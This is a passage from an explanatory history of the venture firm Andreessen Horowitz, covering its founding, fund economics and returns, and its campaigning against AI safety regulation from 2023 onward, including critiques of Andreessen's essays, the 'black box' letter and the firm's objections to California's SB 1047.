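# Andreessen Horowitz: its history and its turn to campaigning on AI policy

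## How the firm was founded and grew, 2009 to 2026

Andreessen Horowitz is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California, that invests other people's money in young private companies in exchange for a share of ownership. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz opened it in July 2009 with $300 million. The 16 in its short name, a16z, is the number of letters between the first and last letters of the full name. By April 2026 the firm managed more than $100 billion and, late in this history, had become one of the most active opponents of AI safety regulation in the United States.

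Both founders had run technology companies before they set up a firm to finance them. As a student at the University of Illinois, Andreessen and another programmer wrote Mosaic, the graphical browser that opened the Web to non-specialists. He then co-founded Netscape, whose browser took more than 90 percent of the market after its release in 1994 but lost its lead when Microsoft bundled a rival with Windows. Horowitz had been a product manager at Netscape, which AOL bought in 1999 for $10 billion. That year the two men started Loudcloud, an early cloud-computing company. After the dot-com crash hit it hard, they turned it into a software maker, Opsware, which they sold in 2007 for $1.6 billion, according to Friend's New Yorker profile of Andreessen, *Tomorrow's Advance Man* (2015). From 2003 they also invested $10 million in fifty startups, including Facebook and Twitter.

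A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners, which are outside investors such as university endowments and pension funds. It invests the money over three or four years and collects the proceeds over the rest of a ten-year term. Each year it charges a management fee, usually 2 percent of the fund, whatever the results. It also keeps a share of any profit, usually 20 percent, though Friend put the share at 30 percent for the top firms, including a16z. At 2 percent, the annual fee is $6 million on a $300 million fund and $300 million on $15 billion. A firm that can keep raising bigger funds therefore earns a great deal before anyone knows whether it invested well. Late in 2022, Newcomer and Mathews estimated in *Andreessen Horowitz Conquered Venture Capital Without Breaking a Sweat* that a16z was taking in about $500 million a year in management fees alone.

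### A firm modelled on a talent agency

Venture capital profits come from very few companies. Before the launch, Andy Rachleff, a former venture capitalist and a friend of the founders, told them that about fifteen technology companies a year reach $100 million in annual revenue, and that these make up 98 percent of the market value of the companies that go public. The new firm had to attract the founders of those companies without a track record.

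Andreessen and Horowitz went for advice to Michael Ovitz, a co-founder of the Hollywood talent agency Creative Artists Agency. Ovitz told them to treat the entrepreneur as a client and to offer services that other firms did not. Most venture firms of the time were small, and each partner looked after his own companies with a little shared help. General partners at a16z took about $300,000 a year, when the industry standard was at least $1 million. The firm used the savings to hire specialists in recruiting, marketing and business development, and had sixty-five of them by 2015. It also brought some two thousand established companies a year to its offices to meet its startups, which were looking for customers.

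Horowitz and Andreessen designed the firm partly to settle a score with Benchmark, which had financed Loudcloud. A Benchmark partner once asked Horowitz in front of his co-founders when he was going to get a "real C.E.O." Horowitz told Friend that a16z was "always the anti-Benchmark." He and Andreessen hired only people who had founded or run companies as general partners, and they believed that founders usually make the best chief executives.

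Rivals copied a16z's services, though they were unsure that the services helped startups much, and many privately thought them a marketing tool. Doug Leone of Sequoia Capital, widely considered the leading firm in Silicon Valley, said that a16z had pushed his firm to do more marketing. Sequoia hired an in-house publicist and two more specialists.

The firm also sought publicity, at a time when most venture capitalists avoided reporters. Andreessen and Horowitz gave interviews from the start, and Margit Wennmachers, a technology publicist, built them an eight-person marketing department. In 2011 Andreessen published "Why Software Is Eating the World" in the Wall Street Journal, arguing that technology companies were taking over large parts of the economy, from books and films to finance, farming and national defense. People in the industry still quote the title. The essay was also a case for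 the firm's own business, because if Andreessen was right, there would be many more than fifteen companies worth owning, and they would be larger. Horowitz (2024) used it this way in *New Funds, New Era*, writing that software had made each of the firm's fields, such as games or crypto, as big as the whole venture market had been in 2009, and that each now needed its own fund and team.

By 2015 Andreessen was posting on Twitter about a hundred times a day, on subjects including net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Relations with the press later soured. The firm now publishes its own newsletter, run by an in-house "New Media" team, according to a16z's *About Us*. So when its partners took up AI policy, they already had a large audience and staff dedicated to reaching it.

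### From $300 million to $100 billion

The first fund took three months to raise. The second, $650 million in November 2010, took three weeks. Other venture firms were struggling to raise money at the time, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Andreessen Horowitz raises $650 million venture fund* (2010). Funds of $1.5 billion followed in 2012 and 2014, and by March 2014 the firm managed $4 billion. It raised $9 billion in January 2022, $7.2 billion in April 2024 and just over $15 billion in January 2026. In *Why Are We Here?* (2026), Horowitz put that last sum at over 18 percent of all venture capital raised in the United States in 2025.

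His two announcements give the split by fund:

| Fund | April 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth (later-stage companies) | $3.75 billion | $6.75 billion |
| Infrastructure | $1.25 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Apps | $1 billion | $1.7 billion |
| American Dynamism (defense, space, manufacturing) | $600 million | $1.176 billion |
| Games | $600 million | not listed |
| Bio + Health | not listed | $700 million |
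| Other venture strategies | not listed | $3 billion |

The firm raised more money in 2026. *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), by the firm's lawyers at Cooley, lists a fifth crypto fund of $2.2 billion in May and the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund in August. The Machine Age Fund invests in the hardware that AI runs on (chips, memory, networking and storage) and in data centers, robots and AI appliances for the home. In its announcement, a16z argued that hardware suppliers are used to growing 20 to 30 percent a year at most, while AI demand requires triple-digit growth. It also said that hardware startups had gone from a small part of the deals it sees to over 20 percent.

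The firm had over $100 billion in assets as of April 30, 2026, according to its own page, a16z's *Who We Are*. Published totals differ mainly because they come from different months. A filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, gave $74.7 billion in March 2025, according to AUM13F's *Ah Capital Management LLC*. The $90 billion figure dates from the January 2026 fundraising. In April, Weiss (2026) reported from SEC data in *Top crypto VCs like Paradigm and a16z see portfolio values shrink* that the firm's holdings had passed $100 billion.

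### The rival's sum

Some early bets paid off quickly. In 2009 the firm put $50 million into Skype, which was then in a lawsuit over its technology, and made four times its money when Microsoft bought the company two years later. In 2012 it invested $100 million in GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and it received more than $1 billion when Microsoft bought GitHub in 2018. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange the firm first backed in 2013, had by 2022 given it the highest return in its history, according to Newcomer and Mathews. The firm also backed the shopping site Fab, which was once valued at a billion dollars but sold for about $30 million.

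The firm invested $250,000 in Instagram at the start and made $78 million, 312 times its money, when Facebook bought the company. That was equal to about a quarter of the first fund. Even a very high multiple on a small stake adds little to a large fund's returns, as a rival venture capitalist argued in an email to Friend in 2015.

The first four funds raised about $4 billion. Limited partners in a top firm hope for five to ten times their money, so the funds would have to return roughly $20 billion to $40 billion. The rival estimated that a16z owned an average of 7.5 percent of each company, because it had put so much of its money into late, expensive rounds. For stakes of that size to produce those returns, the companies' combined value would have to be about thirteen times the returns. The rival put that value at $240 billion to $480 billion, which implies a starting figure of roughly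 $3.6 billion, slightly less than the firm had raised. Facebook was then worth $218 billion.

When Friend began to go through this with Andreessen, Andreessen made a rude gesture and said "we're elephant hunting, going after big game!" When Friend pressed him on the size of the funds, Andreessen argued that even if only fifteen companies a year matter, those companies now make more money than they used to, and he would bet that their number was rising. Diane Mulcahy, an investor in venture funds and a critic of the industry, disagreed. "Venture doesn't scale," she said, because investing more money does not create more billion-dollar companies.

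In January 2026, on the day the firm announced its $15 billion, the newsletter Not Boring published *a16z*, an essay by Packy McCormick that includes figures relevant to the dispute. McCormick, who discloses his ties to the firm, had advised its crypto arm for more than two years, and Andreessen is an investor in his fund. The firm republished the essay in its own newsletter. The returns in the essay are unaudited, run to September 30, 2025, and exclude the biotech funds.

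McCormick replies to the rival that the companies in the first four funds were worth a total of $853 billion, counting each at its latest valuation or its value when the firm distributed its shares. That is well above $480 billion, but it proves less than it seems to because the rival's calculation depends on the firm owning 7 or 8 percent of the value counted. The firm owned far less of the largest companies. By McCormick's own account, the second fund bought $50 million of Facebook stock at a valuation of $34 billion, a stake of about 0.15 percent.

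The funds' returns are better evidence, and they are good. After fees, the third fund and a parallel fund raised beside it were together worth 9.1 times what investors had paid in. Investors had received half of that, about $7 billion, in cash, and the rest was the estimated value of shares the fund still held. David Clark of VenCap, an investor since that fund, told McCormick that the firm delivers "consistent" threefold returns, with an occasional fund at five times or more. If the other three early funds only tripled their money, the four together would be worth a little over five times what investors put in, the bottom of the range that the rival thought out of reach. By this rough estimate, Andreessen was right about the early funds, though much of their return came from two companies in the third, Coinbase and the data company Databricks. Databricks alone made up 23 percent of the net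 value of all the firm's funds, at a price that private investors had set.

It is not yet clear how well the later, much larger funds will do. Those from 2018 stood at 7.3 times, those from 2021 at 1.4 and those from 2022 at 1.5. Young funds tend to look poor, as the third fund did in 2016, when the Wall Street Journal placed it just outside the top quarter of funds of its age. But the returns in the rival's calculation are harder to reach with larger funds. With stakes of 8 percent, the firm's average in 2015, a five- to tenfold return on $15 billion requires companies worth a combined total of about $940 billion to $1.9 trillion. Anne Martin, who runs Wesleyan University's endowment and has backed a16z since its first fund, uses the less demanding target of getting the money back once, which a $1.6 billion fund can do with 8 percent of a single company worth $20 billion. She told McCormick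 that such companies are rare and that a16z "seems to have quite a few of them."

McCormick also writes that for a16z to return funds this large, "staying out of politics is no longer an option," because the firm would need to back very large companies, and those would have to win in industries where governments set the terms.

### Registration, crypto and defense

Until 2019 the firm relied on an exemption that spares venture capital funds from registering with the SEC as investment advisers. *Andreessen Horowitz's New Structure* (2019) explains that, to qualify, a fund may put no more than 20 percent of its money into anything other than shares bought directly from private companies. Crypto tokens, public stocks and shares bought second-hand from founders or early investors count toward that limit.

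In April 2019 a16z gave up the exemption and registered with the SEC. The Forbes cover story *Andreessen Horowitz Is Blowing Up The Venture Capital Model (Again)* (2019) called this a costly move, since it meant reviews of all 150 people at the firm, which then managed nearly $10 billion. In return the partners could buy whatever they liked, in any proportion. The same year they raised their first dedicated fund for late-stage companies, at $2.26 billion. Registration also put the firm under closer SEC supervision and gave it a direct interest in how the agency writes its rules. Some of the resulting contact is routine, such as a video meeting in August 2026 at which three a16z representatives and SEC staff discussed a proposed change to the form on which private funds report to regulators, according to Levine's memo *Videoconference Meeting with Representatives of Andreessen Horowitz* (2026).

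Crypto brought the firm much closer to Washington. It launched its first dedicated crypto fund in 2018, and each later fund was larger, up to $4.5 billion in 2022. The first fund has paid its investors 5.4 times their money in cash. The value of a crypto portfolio depends heavily on the law, above all on whether a token counts as a security, which would put it under the SEC's rules. In October 2022 the crypto arm hired Collin McCune as its head of government affairs. He and his colleagues made repeated trips to Washington to explain the technology and argue against restricting it, well before the industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections. McCune now runs government affairs for the whole firm, including on AI.

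American Dynamism is the firm's name for its investments in companies that it believes serve the national interest, chiefly in defense, space and manufacturing. The firm had backed the drone maker Skydio in 2016 and the weapons company Anduril in 2019, before the practice had its own fund. Defense startups sell to the government and need introductions at the Pentagon, which the firm could help with through the service model it had used since 2009. Applied Intuition, which makes software for self-driving vehicles, got its first defense customer through one of the firm's customer meetings, its chief executive told McCormick. Another founder recalled a senior official at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys from technology companies, saying that his office takes a16z's recommendations "very seriously." Both men run companies that a16z has financed, so they have reason to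 speak well of it, but their accounts fit the firm's own description of its services to founders, which now range "from marketing and talent to legal and policy."

In its written culture statement, a16z says that, as a firm, it takes public political positions only when they are "directly related to creating new companies," and gives crypto regulation and the rules for listing on the stock market as examples.

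## The turn to AI and the first political declaration, 2023

AI met that test by 2023. The firm invested in 18 AI startups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to a count by the news site The Information that TIME cited. Between June and December 2023, its two founders also published three pieces on how governments should treat AI. In the last one, Horowitz promised money to politicians who agreed.

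### What the firm owned

The firm's best-known AI investments span more than a decade. Each sum below is the total for a round that a16z led or co-led, so it includes other investors' money.

| Company | Business | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks | Data and AI tools for companies | $14 million, September 2013 |
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | $19 million, June 2023; $180 million, January 2025 |
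| Mistral | French developer of language models | €385 million, December 2023 |
| Cursor | AI coding tool | $60 million, August 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Model developer led by Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | $2 billion, July 2025 |

Rules on companies that train models would fall most directly on Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab. Mistral would also suffer from limits on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model. Such limits would also affect Databricks, which accounts for much of the value of the firm's funds, because it helps customers run open-weight models and released one of its own in 2024. ElevenLabs trains its own models, but it probably faces more risk from laws on voice cloning, which regulate a use of AI rather than the training of models. Cursor, which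 SpaceX bought in 2026, grew mainly on models from other companies, so rules on developers would have affected it through the price and choice of those models.

The firm's AI holdings would not all gain from the same law. In 2023 a16z also bought shares in OpenAI, which keeps the weights of its leading models secret. The founders took their public position before two of the five investments in the table, so those two cannot explain it.

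### "Why AI Will Save the World"

At the end of May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A week later, Andreessen took the opposite view in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), a 7,000-word essay published on a16z's website. He told the technology writer Ben Thompson that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington, according to Shin's *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (2023).

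He starts by claiming that intelligence improves nearly everything people care about, from health and income to parenting. He estimates that it has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. He argues that AI would add to that intelligence, giving every child a patient tutor and every scientist an assistant. Point Nine, another venture capital firm, agreed "100%" with this part in *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, but objected to what came after it. Alan Jacobs, a humanities professor who annotated the essay line by line, countered that human intelligence also produced weapons, and that anything looks good if you list only its successes.

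Andreessen then addresses five harms that people fear from AI. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone a "category error." He argues that evolution gave animals a drive to survive, while AI is code that people own and control, and that it will not come alive "any more than your toaster will." He adds that people who fear this outcome cannot say what would prove them wrong, or how anyone would know that danger was near.

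The toaster argument is weak because a system does not have to be alive to pursue a goal. A chess program, for example, plays to win. AI safety researchers worry that training will produce systems that pursue goals nobody intended. Jacobs noted that chatbots had already invented court rulings and stated that they were real, which no one had designed them to do. He also pointed out that Andreessen called AI "infinitely compassionate" early on and mere code a few pages later.

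Andreessen has a stronger case when he asks for a test. In early 2024 the British House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee reported in *Large language models and generative AI* that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk from AI, and it thought fears of human extinction were exaggerated. But the committee saw the lack of indicators as a reason for closer scrutiny, and it recommended mandatory safety tests for the highest-risk models.

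On hate speech and misinformation, Andreessen worries about censorship. He accepts that every country bans some content, but he concludes from the fights over social media that any system for restricting the worst speech will grow until officials and activists use it against whatever they dislike. This is a serious argument against letting governments decide what chatbots may say, but it has little bearing on whether someone should check if a model can help build a weapon. Andreessen blurs the two issues by using "AI alignment" to mean the control of speech, when researchers mostly use it for the technical problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend.

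His answer on jobs is standard economics. Machines make goods cheaper, people spend the savings on other things, and the new demand creates new jobs. Better tools also make workers more productive, so employers bid up their wages. This fits past technologies well. Andreessen extends it to an AI that can do all human work, but the argument is weaker there, because in the past the new jobs went to people when machines could not do them. He replies that if AI took the new jobs as well, the cycle would repeat and prices would fall almost to zero. He does not explain where people with no wages or investments would get even a small income.

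Andreessen dismisses the worry that AI will increase inequality, arguing that the owner of a technology earns the most by selling it to everybody, as Tesla did by moving from a sports car to cheaper models. This is a good reason to expect that most people will get to use AI, but a weaker reason to expect that they will share in the profits.

### Where "regulate use, not development" comes from

Andreessen accepts only one of the five harms, that AI will help bad people do bad things. He argues that a ban would be hopeless because AI is "math and code," which is much easier to obtain than plutonium, and stopping its spread would require a world government that watched every computer. Hacking, theft, terrorism and making bioweapons are already crimes, and he says he knows of no proposed misuse that is legal. He adds, "And if a new bad use is identified, we ban that use." This is the origin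 of the position that the firm's policy staff later shortened to "regulate use, not development," as in a16z's podcast episode *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*.

He was wrong that existing law covered everything. Publishing AI-made sexual images of a real adult without consent became a federal crime only in 2025. But Congress addressed that gap as he had proposed, by banning that use of AI.

Very large harms, such as an engineered pandemic, are a harder case because punishing someone afterwards is little help. For these, Andreessen relies on defenses such as AI that finds security holes or helps to counter biological attacks, and cryptographic signatures that show which videos are real. The essay ends with a plan for governments and companies to build these defenses together, which partly answers Jacobs's objection that nobody would build them if government had to stay out. But the plan depends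 on defenders keeping up with attackers, and Andreessen gives no evidence that they will.

### Baptists, bootleggers and China

Much of the essay is about motives. Andreessen borrows economists' idea that two groups push for restrictions. When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they thought drink was destroying society, and bootleggers profited because it removed their legal competition. In AI, he writes, the Baptists are those who sincerely fear disaster ("strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it"). The bootleggers are chief executives who want rules that only large companies can afford to follow. He says the bootleggers usually win, and cites the 2010 banking reform, after which the biggest banks grew bigger.

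Regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage, is a real danger, and the Lords committee also called the risk "real and growing." But the committee noted that developers of open and closed models were each seeking rules that suited them. Andreessen looks at only one side. He counts paid safety researchers as bootleggers, and when Jacobs followed one of his links on people "paid to attack AI," he found a Stanford project that had reported benefits as well as concerns. Jacobs also pointed out that Andreessen gets richer the more AI succeeds. Neither man's point about motives settles whether AI is dangerous. Andreessen concedes this when he writes that the Baptists may be right and still serve as cover.

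His last argument is that the greatest risk is China winning. He describes the Chinese government's aim for AI as population control, and wants the United States and its allies to build AI as fast as they can. He also wants "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever." These two demands are in tension, since a Chinese company can download an American open model as easily as anyone else. Andreessen never addresses this conflict. One could answer that American models would then become the world's standard, and he does call for dominance "inside China itself."

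### The "Techno-Optimist Manifesto"

In October 2023 Andreessen published a second piece, 5,000 words long, which Fortune (2023) described as a defense of infinite growth and libertarian capitalism. It went further than the June essay.

In June Andreessen had called developing AI a moral obligation. Now he wrote that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that deaths it would have prevented, had no one held it back, were "a form of murder." 404 Media put the phrase in its headline, *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. If the technology works, delaying it does lead to deaths, and regulators can easily overlook people who die because a product does not exist yet. But the count also has to include anyone a badly tested system would kill, and Andreessen leaves them out.

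The manifesto also lists enemies, which Andreessen described as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas." They include "existential risk," "sustainability," "trust and safety," "tech ethics" and "risk management," as well as the "ivory tower" and its credentialed experts. In June he had at least acknowledged that a moral panic can start from a legitimate concern. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) judged that he would have had a powerful argument about the risks of slowing down if he had stopped before the list.

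### The letter to Biden and the "black box"

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. The order called for a study of open-weight models but did not ban them. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which carried out the study, later wrote that the order recognized the importance of maximizing the models' benefits while managing their risks. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani, three researchers who favor openness, summed up the order in *What the executive order means for openness in AI* as "good news on paper, but the devil is in the details."

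Within days of the order, a16z organized an open letter to Biden. The signatories objected to the order's broad definitions and warned against restricting open-source AI (McNamara, *Open Source AI*, 2023). They included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. Horowitz later told reporters that parts of the order were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture," according to Axios (*AI startups and academics get louder in DC*, 2024).

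One sentence in the letter damaged the firm's credibility with researchers. The signatories wrote that advocates of safety rules often call AI models a "black box," but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue." They did not say which advancements. The firm used the same sentence in its written evidence to the Lords committee, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website by campaigners who believe that advanced AI could kill everyone. The firm's own documents support this account. Martin Casado, an a16z general partner, told a Senate forum on December 6 that advances "have now solved this problem," in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023). His statement shares whole passages with the British evidence, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, in which the firm even told the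 committee that "America's AI leadership is crucial."

The claim mattered to the firm's case. Casado argued that open-source software is safe because thousands or millions of people can read every line and find the flaws. But a language model's weights are billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them why the model gave a particular answer. So if models are still black boxes, publishing their weights does not give the protection that publishing ordinary code does.

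AI models are still black boxes. Neel Nanda runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. He said that almost any machine learning researcher "should have known that this statement was false." Leo Gao of OpenAI said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work." Carmack admitted that he had not proofread the letter and that the sentence was "clearly incorrect," though he did not much care about the issue. Casado conceded the point when pressed. The campaigners knew of no attempt by the firm or the signatories to correct the record with either government.

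The Lords committee did not adopt the claim. It cited a16z's evidence on other matters but still described how a model reaches an answer as a "black box," and said work to improve this was underway.

That work has produced results. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, credits Chris Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic program of opening the black box, which most people had long thought impossible. In late 2024 the research lab Transluce studied why a small Meta model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. It found strong activity in parts of the model associated with dates, the September 11 attacks and Bible verses, where 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the activity linked to dates and verses, the model answered correctly. A year after the letter, it took a specialist team to explain this one simple mistake. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*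 (September 2025), by a large group of researchers, still listed many unsolved problems.

The Transluce work supports a more modest version of Casado's argument. Meta had published the model's weights, so outsiders could study it without asking permission.

### "Politics and the Future"

On December 14, 2023, the same week that Mistral announced its a16z-led round, the firm published Horowitz's *Politics and the Future* (2023). In about 400 words he announced that the firm would support candidates for office, and gave the test they would have to pass:

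> If a candidate supports an optimistic technology-enabled future, we are for them.

The firm would oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off important technologies." Horowitz called this non-partisan, which it is in the sense that candidates from either party can qualify for the firm's support. But the firm would ignore their views on everything else and would decide for itself what "optimistic" meant. Horowitz went on to discuss AI, crypto and biotechnology, all fields in which the firm invests.

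Andreessen accepted some regulation. He praised the internet rules of the 1990s and asked for clear rules on crypto. But he warned that misguided regulation had killed the nuclear power industry and made climate change worse. There is much truth in this, since reactors emit almost no carbon and US utilities ordered almost no new ones for decades after the 1970s. But the industry's decline had other causes too. Utilities were already canceling reactors before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, partly because demand for electricity had grown more slowly than they expected. The accident then turned many people against nuclear power, and supporters of AI safety rules could cite it as an example of their own. Andreessen still compared AI to nuclear power two years later, in Andreessen and Ellis (2025), *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*.

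Horowitz wanted the law to govern how AI systems behave "without regulating math, FLOPs, methods of R&D." FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual calculations a computer does with decimal numbers. The number used to train a model roughly indicates how capable it will be, and developers can estimate it before training starts. Biden's order therefore used it to set the main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, more than any model then on the market was known to have used.

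A threshold that high spared nearly every startup, so it is an odd example of a rule that protects big companies from small ones. Horowitz's side has a better argument about the future, because a fixed threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. The threshold also measures the size of a training run, which is only loosely related to danger.

Horowitz wrote that the firm was getting involved in politics "for the first time," which is true only in a narrow sense. The firm's crypto arm had been lobbying in Washington since late 2022, and Andreessen had personally backed Mitt Romney for president in 2012 and Hillary Clinton in 2016. In *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023), Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics at George Washington University, mentioned Andreessen's long history of donations and could not see what was new. The new element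 was Horowitz's public commitment, in the firm's name, to spend on candidates according to a stated test.

### The conflict of interest

Karpf's larger complaint was that the firm had promised to fund politicians who help its investments, as corporate political committees normally do, and had presented this as a philosophy. He noted that Andreessen's manifesto lists regulatory capture among its enemies, and joked that it must only count as capture "when someone else is benefiting from it." He also named companies that he thought the firm wanted lawmakers to leave alone, including Civitai, a marketplace for AI models where, according to 404 Media, users could earn rewards for making deepfake pornography of people who had not consented.

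The Midas Project, a group that campaigns for stricter oversight of AI companies, made the same case at greater length in Johnston (2026), *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*. Johnston surveyed 18 of the firm's investments, including companion apps linked to suicide, gambling platforms and a tool for cheating in job interviews. He presented them alongside the firm's political spending, such as its part in launching a $100 million super PAC. The firm did not respond to his request for comment.

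One of the 18 is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from the firm's Speedrun program in October 2025. It uses racks of real phones to run thousands of fake social media accounts, whose AI-generated people advertise products. The accounts first scroll and search like ordinary users so that the platforms do not detect them. Doublespeed's founder had an earlier job advertising supplements to old people, and said such ads "should definitely be like kind of illegal." A leak in December 2025 showed which products Doublespeed's accounts were advertising, and Johnston reports that they included supplements.

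Johnston chose the firm's "most notorious" investments, so these 18 companies, from a portfolio of hundreds, don't show how common such cases are. Most of the cases involve harmful uses of AI or ordinary consumer harm, which the firm says the law should punish. They are therefore weak evidence for regulating how companies build models, but better evidence that a16z also has money at stake in laws on how AI is used. That is a reason to check whether the firm supports such laws when they are proposed.

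The firm answers the charge of self-interest by saying that somebody has to speak for startups. Horowitz wrote that large technology companies are well represented in Washington and want to preserve their monopolies, so "technology startups need a voice." He had a point in 2023, since Cohere, one of the better-funded AI startups, did not hire its first head of government relations until early 2024, Axios reported.

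Some large companies have sided with small ones on open models, though. LeCun signed the 2023 letter while working for Meta. In July 2026, a16z signed another open letter defending open weights, and the other signers included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and IBM as well as Mistral, according to The State of AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign.

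## Lobbying, the Little Tech agenda and the alliance with Trump, 2024 to July 2025

By December 2023, when Horowitz promised money to friendly candidates, the firm had begun hiring people who knew how laws get written. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, had spent nine years in the House of Representatives, the last three at the committee that handles securities law, according to ProPublica's *Lobbying by AH Capital Management, L.L.C. (d/b/a Andreessen Horowitz)*. Jai Ramaswamy, the chief legal officer and a former federal prosecutor, made the legal case against AI bills. Matt Perault, a former policy director at Facebook, later became head of AI policy.

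Organizations that lobby the federal government must report what they spend every quarter. The firm's totals rose quickly until 2025:

| Period | Federal lobbying by a16z |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $950,000 |
| 2024 | $1.8 million |
| 2025 | about $3.5 million |
| January to March 2026 | $660,000 |

The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from *a16z spends $1.49M in Washington lobbying, while rivals mostly sit out* (Alamalhodaei, 2025). The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of corporate influence, gives the 2026 figure and a total of $6.24 million for 2023 to 2025, which leaves about $3.5 million for 2025. Andreessen Horowitz also uses outside lobbyists. In early 2026 it paid five firms a total of $385,000 and used a sixth, McDermott, on health care. Another firm registered to lobby for it in June, according to Raab Government Strategies' *Lobbying Registration* (2026).

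In the first half of 2025 a16z spent $1.49 million on lobbying, a lot for a venture firm. The industry's trade association spent $1.40 million, General Catalyst $500,000 and Sequoia $120,000. The largest technology companies spend far more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Spending is also a poor measure of influence. Alamalhodaei pointed out that Founders Fund, another venture firm, reports almost no lobbying but has close ties to the Pentagon and the White House.

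The federal totals leave out the states, where much of the fight over AI has taken place. Since 2025 the firm has paid one California lobbying company, Axiom Advisors, $360,000, according to the Revolving Door Project. Axiom lobbied against SB 53, a bill on large AI developers, AB 1018, on automated decisions, and AB 1064, on children's use of chatbots. The last two are mainly about how people and companies use AI, which is what the firm says should be regulated. The firm may have wanted better versions of these bills, but the lobbying is a reason to doubt its stated position, "regulate use, not development."

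### The Little Tech agenda

On July 5, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) declared in *The Little Tech Agenda* that bad government policy was "now the #1 threat" to startups. They blamed regulatory capture, as Andreessen had in his 2023 essay, but now stressed its harm to the whole economy. They argued that when successful startups grow dominant and shut out the next ones, competition weakens, productivity grows more slowly, and politics turns into a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. In their view, startups lose partly because, unlike big companies, they "do not show up in Washington D.C."

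As in Horowitz's 2023 post, the firm would judge politicians on a single issue, which was now their support for Little Tech. It would also work with politicians who fell between support and opposition. The founders complained about investigations of crypto companies, pressure on banks to drop startups as customers, defense contracts that favored established suppliers, and a proposed tax on unrealized capital gains. Their requests included more nuclear power and more skilled immigration.

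Andreessen Horowitz invests in small companies and so wants them to do well, but critics often object that a firm this large cannot speak for them. In August 2024 it told a California senator that it had over $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers. Andreessen's seat on Meta's board, which he has held since 2008, is harder to reconcile with speaking for small companies than the firm's size is. As a director he has a legal duty to act in Meta's interest, and Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* called Meta "the most anti-little tech company around."

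In the agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz also objected that regulators were stopping big companies from buying startups. Such sales can benefit both the buyers and the startups' owners, but they can also reduce competition. Investors make money from them, as a16z did when Facebook bought Instagram, and the buyer has one fewer possible competitor.

### What SB 1047 required

Many AI bills exempt small developers, which should matter a great deal to a firm that opposes such bills on behalf of startups. The best test of whether it does is SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations in training, the threshold in Biden's order.

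Developers of such models would have had to write a safety plan, test each model for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, protect it from theft and be able to shut it down. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor and certify the risks to a new state agency under penalty of perjury. For a first violation, the state attorney general could have sought a fine of 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 percent for later violations.

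Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, accused a16z and Y Combinator, a startup incubator that also campaigned against the bill, of misleading founders about it. Ramaswamy replied on August 2 in a 14-page letter, a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024). Comparing the two letters shows which of a16z's objections are valid.

The argument about startups was the weakest. Ramaswamy wrote that even young AI startups "routinely" spend more than $100 million on training, citing as evidence startups that had raised more than that. But the bill counted the cost of training a single model, and a company that raises $100 million also has to pay for staff, offices and other models. He predicted that progress in computing would soon bring many startups over the threshold. That would follow if the bill had counted only computing operations, but a new model also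 had to cost $100 million to train, so cheaper computing would have let startups train bigger models without coming under the law.

Ramaswamy had a better point about fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. The bill covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost. He added that at least three models already exceeded this figure. But those were among the largest models of Google, Meta and OpenAI, and he was counting the computing used to train them from scratch. Few startups would have used that much computing, nearly a third of the 10^26 threshold, just to adapt someone else's model.

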